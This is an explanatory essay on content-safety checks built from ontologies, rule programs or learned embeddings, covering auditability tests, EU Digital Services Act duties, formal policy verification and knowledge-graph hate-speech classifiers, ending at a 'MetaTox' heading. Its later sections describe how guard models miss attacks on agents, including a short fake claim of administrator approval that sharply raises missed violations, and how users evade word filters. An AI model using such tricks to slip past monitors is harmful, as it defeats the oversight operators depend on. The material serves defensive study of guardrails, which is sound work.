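# Content-Safety Checks Built on Ontologies or on Learned Embeddings

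## How the two kinds of check work and what auditing one means

A content-safety check is software that decides whether a message breaks a content policy or falls outside the subjects a system handles. Social networks run these checks on posts, and companies that deploy chat assistants run them on users' messages and the assistant's answers. The content policy is the written statement of what the platform or AI system allows and forbids. The topic boundary is a separate limit on subjects, and it can exclude harmless ones. For example, a bank's assistant may decline to discuss football.

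The builders of a content-safety check can define the line between acceptable and unacceptable content in categories, definitions and rules that a person can read, or they can collect examples from both sides and train a model to separate them. The choice matters most to people who did not build the check, such as a regulator, a researcher or a user whose post was removed. Auditability is how far these outsiders can trace, repeat, test and contest the check's decisions. The two approaches are hard to compare in practice because most recent systems mix them, and the written part, which seems easier to audit, may have little to do with how a given decision was reached.

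### From word lists to rule programs

The simplest explicit check is a word list. A script compares each message with a list of forbidden strings and masks or blocks any match. Anyone can read the list, but the script matches strings without regard to context. Forum filters aimed at "ass" have turned "assistance" into "***istance", and early spam filters often blocked the English town name Penistone. Users get around such filters by putting a symbol or an invisible soft hyphen between two letters.

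A taxonomy replaces strings with categories, ideally each with a definition. In a flat taxonomy, the categories form a single list. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for judging prompts and responses, uses 14 hazard categories from MLCommons, a body that sets shared standards for AI. A hierarchical taxonomy arranges categories from broad to narrow, so an author can attach a rule to a broad category and an exception to a narrow one. WildGuard, a comparable model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 13 kinds of harm under four broad risk domains. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of how language models treat reclaimed slurs, points out that WildGuard's category for toxic language and hate speech has no definition. With only a category name, an outsider has little to check a verdict against.

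An ontology is a formal model of concepts, their properties and their relations, from which software can draw inferences. It has many kinds of relation, while a taxonomy has only one, "is a kind of". If an author records that a skimmer is a card-copying device and that card-copying devices serve payment fraud, software can infer that a skimmer serves payment fraud. Such facts are often stored in a knowledge graph, which holds pairs of entities joined by a named relation.

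The same treatment works on the policy's own rules. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, broke the public policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 atomic rules, each the smallest condition that someone can check against a case. Some concern what an image or text shows, some the setting (an audience of children, say), and some the purpose, such as condemning violence. The researchers then labelled 92 relations between rules with four types:

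- an override, where an exception defeats a prohibition;
- a gate, where one rule must hold before another applies;
- a threshold, where one rule moves the line that another draws;
- independence, where two rules bear on a case without affecting each other.

A case activates part of this graph. If that part yields a single outcome, the case is decidable. If missing context could change the outcome, the case is underdetermined and the check defers the decision, an option that a plain block-or-allow filter lacks.

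A rule program makes these relations executable. Its inputs are the answers to predicates, narrow true-or-false questions about a text, such as whether it names a protected group. A clause against hateful comparisons might read:

```
block if names_protected_group
     and dehumanising_comparison
     and not quoted_to_condemn
```

The program returns the same verdict every time it gets the same answers, and a reader can work out that verdict by hand. One can also use logic to check a set of such rules for contradictions, within limits that depend on the language the rules are written in.

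### From example texts to models that read the policy

Many learned checks start from an embedding, a vector that a trained model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The simplest design stores the embeddings of some forbidden messages and blocks any new message whose similarity to one of them passes a threshold. The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls towards 0 as they diverge. To restrict messages to certain topics, the builder can instead block those that lie too far from every permitted example.

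A linear classifier needs no stored examples once training ends. It computes a score w · x + b, where x is the embedding of the message, and training sets the weights w and the offset b so that as many labelled examples as possible fall on the correct side of zero. It is the simplest kind of learned classifier, a model that learns its decision boundary from labelled examples. The trained weights define a direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of unnamed dimensions.

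A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a policy. Google's ShieldGemma, for instance, takes a text and a policy definition and calculates the probability of a violation from how likely "Yes" is relative to "No" as its answer. A probability above 0.5 counts as a violation.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of examples labeled under a policy. The classifier never receives the policy and has to infer the rule from similarities among the examples, so changing the policy means retraining. OpenAI's alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, takes the policy and the message together at run time and returns a classification along with its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, developers supply their own taxonomy, definitions and thresholds.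 OpenAI acknowledges that the model takes more time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it.

A model that reads the policy at run time has features of both kinds of check. Its rules are as explicit as a taxonomy's, but it applies them in a learned way, as a classifier does.

### One message, two records

Suppose a customer asks a bank's customer assistant, "Someone skimmed my card at a petrol station. How do skimmers work, so I can spot one next time?" The message is harmless, but a thief might also ask how skimmers work. The policy, scores and thresholds that follow are invented.

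The bank's taxonomy has three levels. "Crime" includes "Payment fraud", which is divided into two narrow categories. Clause 4.2.1 blocks questions about how fraud works, and clause 4.2.2 allows reports of fraud and questions about avoiding it. The customer's message fits both, so clause 4.2.3 breaks the tie by allowing the message unless the customer asks for parts or building instructions. The customer asks for neither, so the check allows the message.

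The embedding check compares the message with a file of forbidden examples. The closest example is "How does a card skimmer work and where can I buy one?", with a similarity of 0.83. This is above the bank's threshold of 0.78, so the check blocks the message even though the policy allows it. Blocking content that the policy allows is called over-refusal.

| Record | Taxonomy check | Embedding check |
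|---|---|---|
| Versions | Policy 3.1; predicate model 6 | Embedding model 2; example file 14 |
| Findings | Asks how fraud works: yes. Wants to avoid fraud: yes. Asks for parts or instructions: no. | Closest forbidden example: no. 212. Similarity: 0.83. |
| Ground | Clause 4.2.3 | Threshold of 0.78 |
| Verdict | Allow | Block |

The scores in this example are invented, and different ones could have changed the verdicts, but the two checks would still differ in what they record. Suppose the taxonomy check had wrongly answered "no" to the question about avoiding fraud. It would have blocked the message under clause 4.2.1, and a reviewer could have found the false answer in the log. Suppose instead that the customer rewrites the message as "My card got skimmed. What should I look for on a card reader?" and the similarity drops to 0.64, so the embedding check lets it through. The customer wants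 the same thing as before, but a reviewer can't tell from the record why the score dropped. This fault, in which rewording a message changes the verdict without changing the meaning, is called brittleness.

The two kinds of check also differ in how they are repaired. The bank could raise its embedding threshold to 0.85, but that would release every message scoring between 0.78 and 0.85, whatever its subject. It could instead add permitted examples and compare distances to both files, but that would shift the results for neighbouring messages in unknown ways. The embedding record does still give a reviewer an example to inspect, number 212, whereas a linear classifier would give only a score.

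Existing guard models produce both kinds of record. Llama Guard 3 returns a safety flag with a category code, such as S10 for hate. WildGuard returns three yes-or-no answers (whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal) but no category. Chance and Chang call this "policy opacity" because WildGuard's taxonomy appears in its documentation but not in its output. They apply the same term to OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, which returns a score for each published category but does not disclose the threshold at which a score becomes a decision. ShieldGemma, by contrast, has its policy text in the prompt, where anyone can inspect it, but gives no written reasons.

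### The grounding step

The record in the left-hand column shows that the customer wanted to avoid fraud, but not how that was decided. Deciding which concepts or predicates apply to a given text is called the grounding step.

A rule program needs a value for the predicate "dehumanising comparison" before it can apply the clause against hateful comparisons. Matching a list of groups against a list of animals and diseases would wrongly flag "The Catholic school's pet rats won a prize" and miss "Time to call pest control, Catholics have moved in next door". The builder therefore gives the predicate to a person or a trained model, usually a model on large platforms because of the volume of posts. The result is a hybrid check, in which learned models evaluate the predicates and explicit rules combine their outputs.

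The published definition of Llama Guard 3's category S10 covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Chance and Chang argue that a faithful reading exempts a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves. That may well be right, but the definition alone can't determine whether a particular sentence demeans anyone. The model makes that judgment based on its training.

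Lu and colleagues test grounding separately from composition. One task is to identify which atomic rules a case satisfies. Another is to recover the relations among rules from the policy's prose, which was the main bottleneck for the ten models they tested. This result supports having a person write the relations down once, though the model still has to do the grounding. Grounding also involves policy choices. Under the study's labelling guide, annotators left a condition inactive when the evidence for it was ambiguous or merely inferred. The pest-control sentence might pass under this strict standard, because the comparison is only implied. Two platforms could therefore publish the same clause but enforce different policies, if one accepts more inference than the other when grounding it.

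### Where structure enters a system

Explicit structure can enter a largely learned system at four places, and it does different work at each.

A set of harm categories can shape the training labels. WildGuard's builders organised their training data by harm category, though the model's answers don't include those categories. Labels may also reflect more than the written rules. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), a proposal for evaluating rule-governed AI, points out that moderators use context to resolve unclear cases. It therefore treats a model trained on their labels as learning the moderators' way of resolving cases, which need not follow from the rules.

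A developer can also supply structure as input, by placing the policy beside the message, as with gpt-oss-safeguard, or by attaching relevant facts from a knowledge graph. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) describes LEDGER, a system that leaves both the model and the official policy prompt unchanged and learns a separate playbook of working rules. The playbook has version numbers and an index to the policy's sections, and LEDGER cites these rules at run time. Rules supplied this way can influence a verdict but do not determine it.

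When a program combines predicate answers into a verdict, the written rule determines the verdict once the answers are in. OpenAI uses a looser arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out content in the domain, and a reasoning model then sorts that content using a detailed taxonomy. If the small classifier misses a message, the taxonomy is never applied to it.

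The last place is the explanation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models give a verdict and then, in a later turn, a short explanation that quoted the policy verbatim. Software can confirm that a quoted sentence is in the policy, but not that it influenced the verdict. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, an audit model must name a rule before it judges whether a proposed decision follows from the written rules. This order gives a better test of whether the decision is defensible, but it still doesn't show how the original model reached it. Earlier research on machine learning made the same distinction. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) reserves "interpretability" for understanding how a model works as a whole, and notes that "explainability" often refers to explanations of models that nobody can follow directly.

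### Five tests of auditability

"Auditable" is too loose a word to compare systems by. Five narrower questions do better, and a system can pass some and fail others.

1. Can an outsider trace a decision to a written clause? A category code is a start. A clause cited afterwards should count for less than one that took part in the calculation, and the way to tell them apart is to change the clause and see whether the verdict can change.

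2. Does the decision repeat? The tester submits the same message again, then a paraphrase. Learned checks often do well on exact repetition, since a fixed embedding model and a fixed threshold should return the same score each time. A language model that samples its reasoning may not. Paraphrases bring out brittleness, and word lists are as exposed to it as anything learned.

3. Can someone list what the check covers? A taxonomy prints out on a page or two. A file of examples also prints out, but the region of meaning around each example does not. The list lets a reader look for coverage gaps, meaning content that the policy's authors would want caught but for which the check has no category, rule or training examples. Presence on the list does not prove detection.

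4. Does an edit to the policy have a predictable effect? The tester changes one clause, writes down which verdicts ought to flip, and reruns a set of messages. Where a rule program has logged its predicate answers and the edit uses no new predicate, software can work out the flips exactly. With a policy-reading model the edit takes minutes but its effect is a matter for experiment; Chance and Chang found that added definitions changed models' justifications more than their decisions. A conventional classifier needs new labels and retraining.

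5. Can the affected person contest the reason? She needs a claim that she can deny. The bank's customer can answer "you asked for building instructions" by pointing to her own words. She can do nothing with "0.83 against a threshold of 0.78". Research by Vaccaro and colleagues, which *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* cites, found that people contesting automated moderation need consistent explanations tied to specific rules.

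A check could pass all five and still be wrong one time in ten, because none of them measures accuracy. Its mistakes would be easier to find, though.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union has written parts of these tests into law. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act of 2022, in the text from the Council of the EU, requires hosting services, which store content supplied by users, to give a user a statement of reasons when they remove or demote the user's content or suspend the user's account. The statement must give the facts relied on and disclose any use of automated means. If the service is enforcing its own terms, the statement must cite the contractual ground and explain why the content is incompatible with it. The statement must also be specific enough for the user to use the available remedies effectively.

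That comes close to the tests of tracing and contesting. A bare similarity score would presumably fall short. But Article 17 does not require the clause to have been used in the machine's calculation, so a provider could comply with an embedding check by filing each forbidden example under a clause, such as example 212 under clause 4.2.1, and adding an explanation. The bank in the example probably owes its customer no statement, since refusing a question in its own chat window hardly counts as restricting hosted content.

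Online platforms, except small ones, must also accept users' complaints about a decision for at least six months after it is made, and may not settle them by automated means alone. Users can take the dispute to a certified body, whose decisions do not bind the parties.

Article 15 requires providers to publish yearly reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Under Article 37, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors work and requires providers to give them access to data, documentation, staff and testing environments. Its recitals list content moderation among the systems that deserve particular attention, and recommend tests that independently reproduce accuracy figures, run the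 system in a simulated environment or attack it with adversarial inputs. Auditors then reach a conclusion on each obligation with a "high but not absolute" level of assurance. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, the report is published three months after the audit is completed. These rules concern repeating a provider's aggregate figures and give an individual user no right to have a decision rerun.

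The Act is less helpful on coverage and edits. Article 14 requires a provider's terms to describe its restrictions and moderation tools, including algorithmic ones, and requires the provider to tell users about significant changes to those terms. Retraining a classifier without changing the terms does not seem to require such notice. Auditors must consider relevant changes to the service when they draw samples, and Article 40 lets regulators require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. But none of these provisions requires a provider to list what its classifier can detect or to predict what an edited rule will do.

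In practice, decisions are also harder to trace than Article 17 presupposes. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) examines the categories in the public database to which platforms must send their statements of reasons. Each statement takes one of 17 labels from a flat list, three of them catch-alls. The paper cites an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rest on a breach of the provider's own terms rather than a law. The catch-all for "other" breaches of terms includes nudity and age-specific restrictions, although the protection of minors has its own category. Since every specific breach is also a breach of the terms, a provider must choose between two accurate labels with no rule for choosing. The taxonomy is public, mandatory and explicit, yet a reader may still be unable to identify the breached clause from the label. The database also omits the moderated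 content for privacy reasons, so researchers cannot check a label against the original message.

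## What logic can prove about a content policy, and where it stops

In the EU's database, the catch-all label for breaches of a provider's terms overlaps with the specific labels. If someone has written the categories in a formal language, a program called a reasoner can derive their consequences and search the policy for mistakes like this before anyone files a statement, without seeing any messages.

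### Faults that show before the first message

Suppose the bank's policy contains these invented rules:

```
1  block if names_card_copying_device
2  allow if wants_to_avoid_fraud
3  block if asks_for_instructions
        and (card_skimming or phishing)
4  escalate if insider_report
```

Rules 1 and 2 contradict each other. The reasoner searches for a combination of true and false answers under which the policy both blocks and allows the same content, and it finds the case of a customer who names a skimmer because she wants to avoid one. The policy writer can then add a rule that decides which of the two takes priority.

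Rule 4 can never fire because no message can count as an insider report. The bank defines an insider report as a customer message written by an employee, but elsewhere in its ontology it states that employees do not write customer messages. Running the system would not expose the mistake, because a rule that never fires creates no log entries.

Rule 3 was meant to cover all payment fraud, but it lists only the two subcategories that existed when it was written. Someone later adds refund scams under payment fraud. If the reasoner then searches for a request for payment-fraud instructions that rule 3 doesn't cover, it will return one about refund scams. If the rule had used `payment_fraud` instead of the list, it would have covered the new subcategory too.

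*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes how software can check policies written in Datalog, a rule language from database research, for allow and deny rules that conflict and for rules that a more general rule makes redundant. These policies govern the actions of AI agents, such as sending email, but the same checks would work on rules about messages. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a system that turns policy documents into rules and uses a solver to find those that both require and forbid the same thing. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a commercial version that reports rules that may conflict and variables that no rule uses, according to its documentation page *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionQualityReport*.

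These searches always finish if the policy uses only a fixed set of yes-or-no predicates. Thirty predicates allow about a billion combinations, and a solver rarely has to try them all. Policies that count things are harder to analyse. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers a rule language with two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. Rules in this language can imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a given set of them ever blocks anything. The question becomes decidable if counters only rise and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Suspending users at their third strike meets these conditions, but also deducting strikes for good behaviour breaks them, though that particular policy may still be easy to analyse.

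A classifier's weights can't be checked this way, because they contain no clauses to compare. Contradictions enter a classifier through its labels. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found one while trying to derive written rules from a test set for business agents. In one task, the agent should refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but in another with almost the same wording, it should answer, so no single rule fits both. If the two were written as rules, a reasoner would report the conflict. Training a classifier on both examples would instead produce some compromise and leave no record of the conflict in the weights. To search for such pairs, an auditor would need access to the training data.

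Consistency alone proves little, since a policy whose only rule is "allow everything" is consistent. Formal rules can also misstate the prose they came from. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a language model translating a policy may omit a clause or add one that the source doesn't support, so they check for requirements with no matching rule and rules with no supporting requirement. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS likewise says that the quality of its product's results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

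### A theorem that binds both designs

A more ambitious goal would be to prove that a check gives the right verdict on every message. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) establishes when such a check can exist. The paper treats a policy as a set of forbidden texts and a guard as any program that always finishes with a verdict of block or pass. A perfect guard would block every forbidden text and pass every other text. If the language model behind the guard can produce every finite text, a perfect guard can exist exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine whether any given text violates it.

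An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose a perfect guard exists. Given any text, a program can try one prompt and random seed after another until the model outputs that text, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every text. The program then runs the guard on the prompt and the text. The guard's verdict is correct by assumption, so this procedure decides the policy.

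For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many errors. If a guard misjudged only finitely many texts, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible. A guard that lets no forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

The proof does not depend on how the guard works, so it covers a rule program, an embedding model with a threshold and a guard model. Randomness does not help, since every randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on some output. The paper also proves a limit on what auditors can check: if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can determine from the code of an arbitrary guard whether it blocks all of them. Such a proof is still possible for particular guards, such as one that blocks everything.

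A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, so a word filter can enforce it perfectly. The forum that printed "***istance" for "assistance" enforced its policy correctly, but the policy was bad. A ban on false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, as is a ban on programs that do something harmful when run. The result also covers messages that would lead a reader to cause harm, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. The paper states that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

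Real systems also limit the length of their outputs, so the set of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, even if only as an impossibly large lookup table. The theorem doesn't set a minimum average error rate either, so a vendor cannot cite it to excuse a guard that fails often.

The theorem gives neither design an advantage. In a hybrid check, the rules that combine the predicates' answers are trivially decidable, so any undecidability comes from the predicates. The theorem also requires a fully defined set of forbidden texts, and "demeans people" does not define one until someone has settled the doubtful cases.

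Exact enforcement is easier when the violation is an action. A monitor that can observe and stop every action only has to compare each one with a list. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people can rely on AI systems, states that, in general, a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can base its decisions only on information that it observes. A social network controls whether a post appears and observes its text, but it cannot observe the author's intent or the readers' later conduct.

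### What the list leaves out

A consistent policy may still have no category for something a user does later. Researchers in medical informatics named this the content completeness problem in the 1990s. It arises because an ontology holds a finite number of concepts and natural language can express any number. Editors can add a missing concept, but only some time after people start using it, and in a large ontology it is hard to tell whether the concept is already there. Some medical vocabularies let users combine existing concepts or add free text instead.

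Suppose thieves begin sticking fake QR codes on parking meters, and someone asks the bank's assistant how to print them. The taxonomy has no category for this. A broad predicate about payment fraud might still catch the request, because the model that evaluates the predicate was trained on far more information about fraud than the bank's list contains. An embedding check doesn't need a complete list of categories, but the request may be far from every stored example, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will be.

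The result for an unlisted case also depends on how the software treats missing facts. Datalog uses a closed-world reading, in which any statement the software cannot derive counts as false. OWL, the web's standard ontology language, uses an open-world reading, in which such a statement is unknown.

If the fake QR code matches no category, a closed-world program treats it as not being payment fraud, and no blocking rule applies. In the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, a denial overrides a permission, and the operator's default applies when the rules produce neither. A policy against harmful content usually allows requests by default, so the QR request gets through. A topic boundary lists the permitted subjects and usually blocks by default, so it also blocks harmless questions about subjects its author didn't think to list.

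Exceptions reverse the effect. The earlier clause against hateful comparisons blocks a message unless the writer quotes the comparison to condemn it. Without evidence of condemnation, a closed-world program blocks the message, while an open-world program cannot reach a conclusion and has to defer, as with the underdetermined cases that Lu and colleagues labelled. AWS's checks similarly flag unstated assumptions. The published clause is worded the same under either reading, so an outsider who wants to predict verdicts must find out which one the software uses.

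### Open texture

Some cases remain undecided even when the list has a category for them. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in "Verifiability" (1945) that no definition of an ordinary concept covers every possible case. If a cat grew to a gigantic size, for example, the definition of "cat" would not settle whether it was still a cat. Waismann called this feature open texture. It differs from vagueness because a word can have open texture even if its meaning has been clear in every case so far.

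The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that officials have to use discretion in such cases, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee.

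Logic cannot settle cases that a content policy's definitions leave open. Suppose a policy defines dehumanising comparisons as comparisons with animals, diseases or objects, and a post calls members of a religion "NPCs", the scripted background characters of video games. A reasoner cannot determine from this definition whether NPCs count as objects, though it can apply either answer consistently once someone has chosen one.

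Careful wording can make a policy less vague. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that apply a policy given in the prompt, bars words such as "inappropriate" and "reasonable" from the exceptions and conditions in its rules. It also requires criteria on which two annotators would agree, and three language models vote on whether the criteria meet that standard. These restrictions make scoring fairer but exclude the kind of rule that moderators argue about, so the scores probably overstate how well a model would apply a real platform's policy.

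Hong and colleagues give an example in which making a policy precise means changing it. An airline's policy bars its agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, but leaves open what counts as asking. They suggest a replacement that code can enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Under that rule, a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing.

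### How grounding errors combine

Even a settled definition needs a model to apply it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks documents against an organisation's policies. Because its logic cannot run on raw text, the system generates a true-or-false question for each basic statement in the rules. Each question can introduce an error, and the rules determine how the errors combine.

The clause against hateful comparisons applies when a post names a protected group, makes a dehumanising comparison, and does not quote the comparison to condemn it. If the model judges each of these three conditions correctly in 95% of true violations, and its errors are independent, the rule catches 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of them. To catch 95%, the model would have to judge each condition correctly about 98.3% of the time.

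When any one of several rules can flag a message, each added rule can add false alarms. If a policy has twenty such rules, and each independently flags 1% of harmless messages, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless message is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. One model often answers all the questions, and irony or an unfamiliar code word could mislead it on several at once. Ray gives bounds that hold no matter how the errors are related. The table applies the same reasoning to these examples and to a pair of backup checks, either of which can block a message.

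| Arrangement | Independent errors | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| One rule needs three answers, each right 95% of the time | Catches 85.7% of violations | 85% to 95% |
| Twenty alternative rules, each with 1% false alarms | Wrongly blocks 18.2% of harmless messages | 1% to 20% |
| Two backup checks, each missing 5% of violations | Both miss 0.25% | 0% to 5% |

The figures in the first two rows improve when errors fall on the same messages. If all three answers fail together, the rule still catches 95% of violations, and if all twenty rules misfire on the same messages, the policy wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless ones. But overlapping errors make backup checks less useful. A second check adds nothing if it misses every violation the first one missed, so an operator who assumes the errors are independent could underestimate missed violations by a factor of twenty.

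A model that judges the whole policy at once has to handle the same distinctions, so this arithmetic does not show that a single learned verdict is better. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) uses language models to extract the facts and a solver to apply the rules. In most cases this beat both putting the policy in the prompt and expressing it as code, with about a tenth of the tokens. But the method is aimed at objective criteria such as tax rules and baggage allowances, and a fact like a suitcase's weight is easier to extract than contempt for a religion.

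### How much of a policy code can enforce

Hong and colleagues tried to measure how many requirements need no learned judgement. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents and found that 61% stated no requirements, while another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven benchmarks had verifiable requirements.

The researchers took two of those seven policies, one for airline customer service and one for an in-car assistant, and treated each sentence as a candidate requirement. For a third setting, medical records, they had a language model write 50 requirements and added 38 from an automated hazard analysis. After they removed sentences that stated no requirement or one the agent could not fulfil, 126 remained.

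Ordinary code could enforce 93 of these requirements, or 74%. The share ranged from 17 of 18 for the car assistant to 34 of 57 for medical records. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups: tone and persona, not inventing information, following a procedure in order, and rules that depend on common sense.

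The researchers then ran agents with and without the coded checks. Without them, agents broke an enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and setting. With the checks, the rate was zero by construction because the same code defined and blocked the violations. Task completion rose from 59% to 72% for the car assistant and from 59% to 67% for medical records, while the gains in the airline tests were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that completion improved because a blocked agent received an error message explaining the problem and could try again.

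Broader rules can interfere more with ordinary tasks. Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule that stops an agent from acting on untrusted text in certain ways. It cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% with prompting alone.

The 74% figure is not a good estimate for content policies, where the share would presumably be far lower. It describes requirements from a small group of unusually precise policies, and most of those requirements concern actions with named fields, such as a ticket number and a user ID. Enforcing a hate-speech policy is much more like judging tone, truth and common sense, where code failed.

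### What a guard can tell apart

In a theory published in July 2026, Ray distinguishes the two situations using the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. Code can exactly enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. Enforcing a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients depends on a model's judgement of what counts as personal data. Any such judgement has a best possible trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked messages, which no rule or wrapper using the same information can improve on.

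Ray concludes that a guard covers only the kinds of violation it can tell apart from acceptable behaviour, whatever its builders designed it for. Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in a set of 60 agent actions and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable ones. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, it caught only 54% of 35 malicious instructions while blocking 10% of 97 ordinary requests. Meta trained it to recognise harmful content, which a malicious instruction to transfer money may not contain. The samples are small, and the instructions were tested without the surrounding conversation, which might have revealed the attacks.

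A builder can get a statistical guarantee by using known violations to set the threshold, provided that future violations resemble them. But the guarantee may be of little practical use. When Ray set a target of missing at most 5% of violations, the procedure made all 23 models in the test block everything, because there were too few examples to justify a looser threshold. At 10%, one of the better models still blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

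The guarantee also fails if an attacker can change what the model reads. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had approved the request, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven models. The transfer cap and the ban on sending after revocation are unaffected because they don't use that text. A content check can't avoid the problem this way, because every predicate depends on text written by the person who wants it published.

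## Experiments that give a classifier a knowledge graph

Some hateful posts make sense only to people with background knowledge, such as what happened at a particular rally. Researchers have tried to give classifiers that knowledge from an encyclopedia or a knowledge graph, sources that the post's author doesn't control. Sheth, Shalin and Kursuncu (2021), in *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media*, were early to argue for this approach, using the word "jihad" as an example. It means a spiritual struggle in ordinary religious writing and violence in extremist propaganda, so a classifier without religious knowledge may flag a pious user as an extremist.

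Anyone can read the facts in a graph, which should help an auditor, but a false fact explains a wrong verdict only if it influenced the model. Several of the best-known experiments did not test whether the graph's facts had any influence.

### From a coded phrase to a verdict

In *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Lin (2022) discusses a tweet that reads "don't worry, charlottesville was just the beginning. we're growing extremely fast". None of its words is hateful, but the tweet refers to the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017 and implies that bigger ones will follow.

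Lin's system begins with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a reference work. In one tweet, the linker finds "charlottesville" and matches it to a Wikipedia page. It gives one confidence score for detecting the name and another for choosing the page, and the system drops the link if either score is too low. Otherwise, the system adds the first two sentences of the page's summary to the tweet and turns the combined text into a single embedding, which a small neural network classifies. The Charlottesville description helped the network because it contained the word "rally".

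The linker can also miss a key term. In one tweet, it overlooked "bernie bros", a pejorative name for supporters of Bernie Sanders, and linked "white males" instead. The network classified the tweet correctly after Lin fixed the link by hand.

A system with a knowledge graph fetches facts instead of a page summary. It can rank facts by their similarity to the post and take the top twenty, for example, or start from the entities in the post and follow the graph's links. It then writes each fact as a short phrase and adds it to the post or, if a language model makes the judgment, to the prompt.

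Lin tested the Wikipedia method on about 12,000 tweets from Latent Hatred, a dataset drawn from American extremist groups. Performance was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. Adding Wikipedia text raised F1 from 0.65 to 0.75 for separating hateful tweets from others, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.41 for sorting implicit hate into six types, such as irony and incitement. Lin also estimated which words had influenced individual verdicts and concluded that the Wikipedia text played only "a supporting role", since words in the tweets were often strong signals already.

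A later test did not reproduce the gain. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) repeated Lin's method on the full dataset of 21,480 tweets with a newer embedding model. Their classifier scored 0.72 without any added text and 0.70 with the Wikipedia sentences. Perhaps the newer embeddings already captured what Wikipedia had added in 2022, though the two studies used different samples of tweets. Adding vectors from ConceptNet, a large graph of commonsense knowledge, gave a score of 0.74.

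Brook and Markov got their best result, 0.75, by asking a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write background for each post without telling it that the task concerned hate speech. The background also made the classifier miss 158 hateful posts that it had caught without the background, and flag 187 harmless ones that it had passed. One of these harmless posts warned readers against becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement. Gemini's description of the movement apparently made the warning look like support. On a second dataset, of misogynous memes, the background raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, but Gemini scored 0.86 when asked to classify the memes directly.

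Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, also use a language model as their source of knowledge, but only for posts that seem to allude to a particular person, place or event. One of their examples is "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which they read as an allusion to enslaved people thrown overboard. Linking "The Atlantic" to its Wikipedia page would not reveal this allusion. However, the model's background knowledge is harder to audit. An outsider can look up a Wikipedia sentence or a graph entry and ask for a correction, but the model writes new background for each post and may invent part of it.

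### MetaTox

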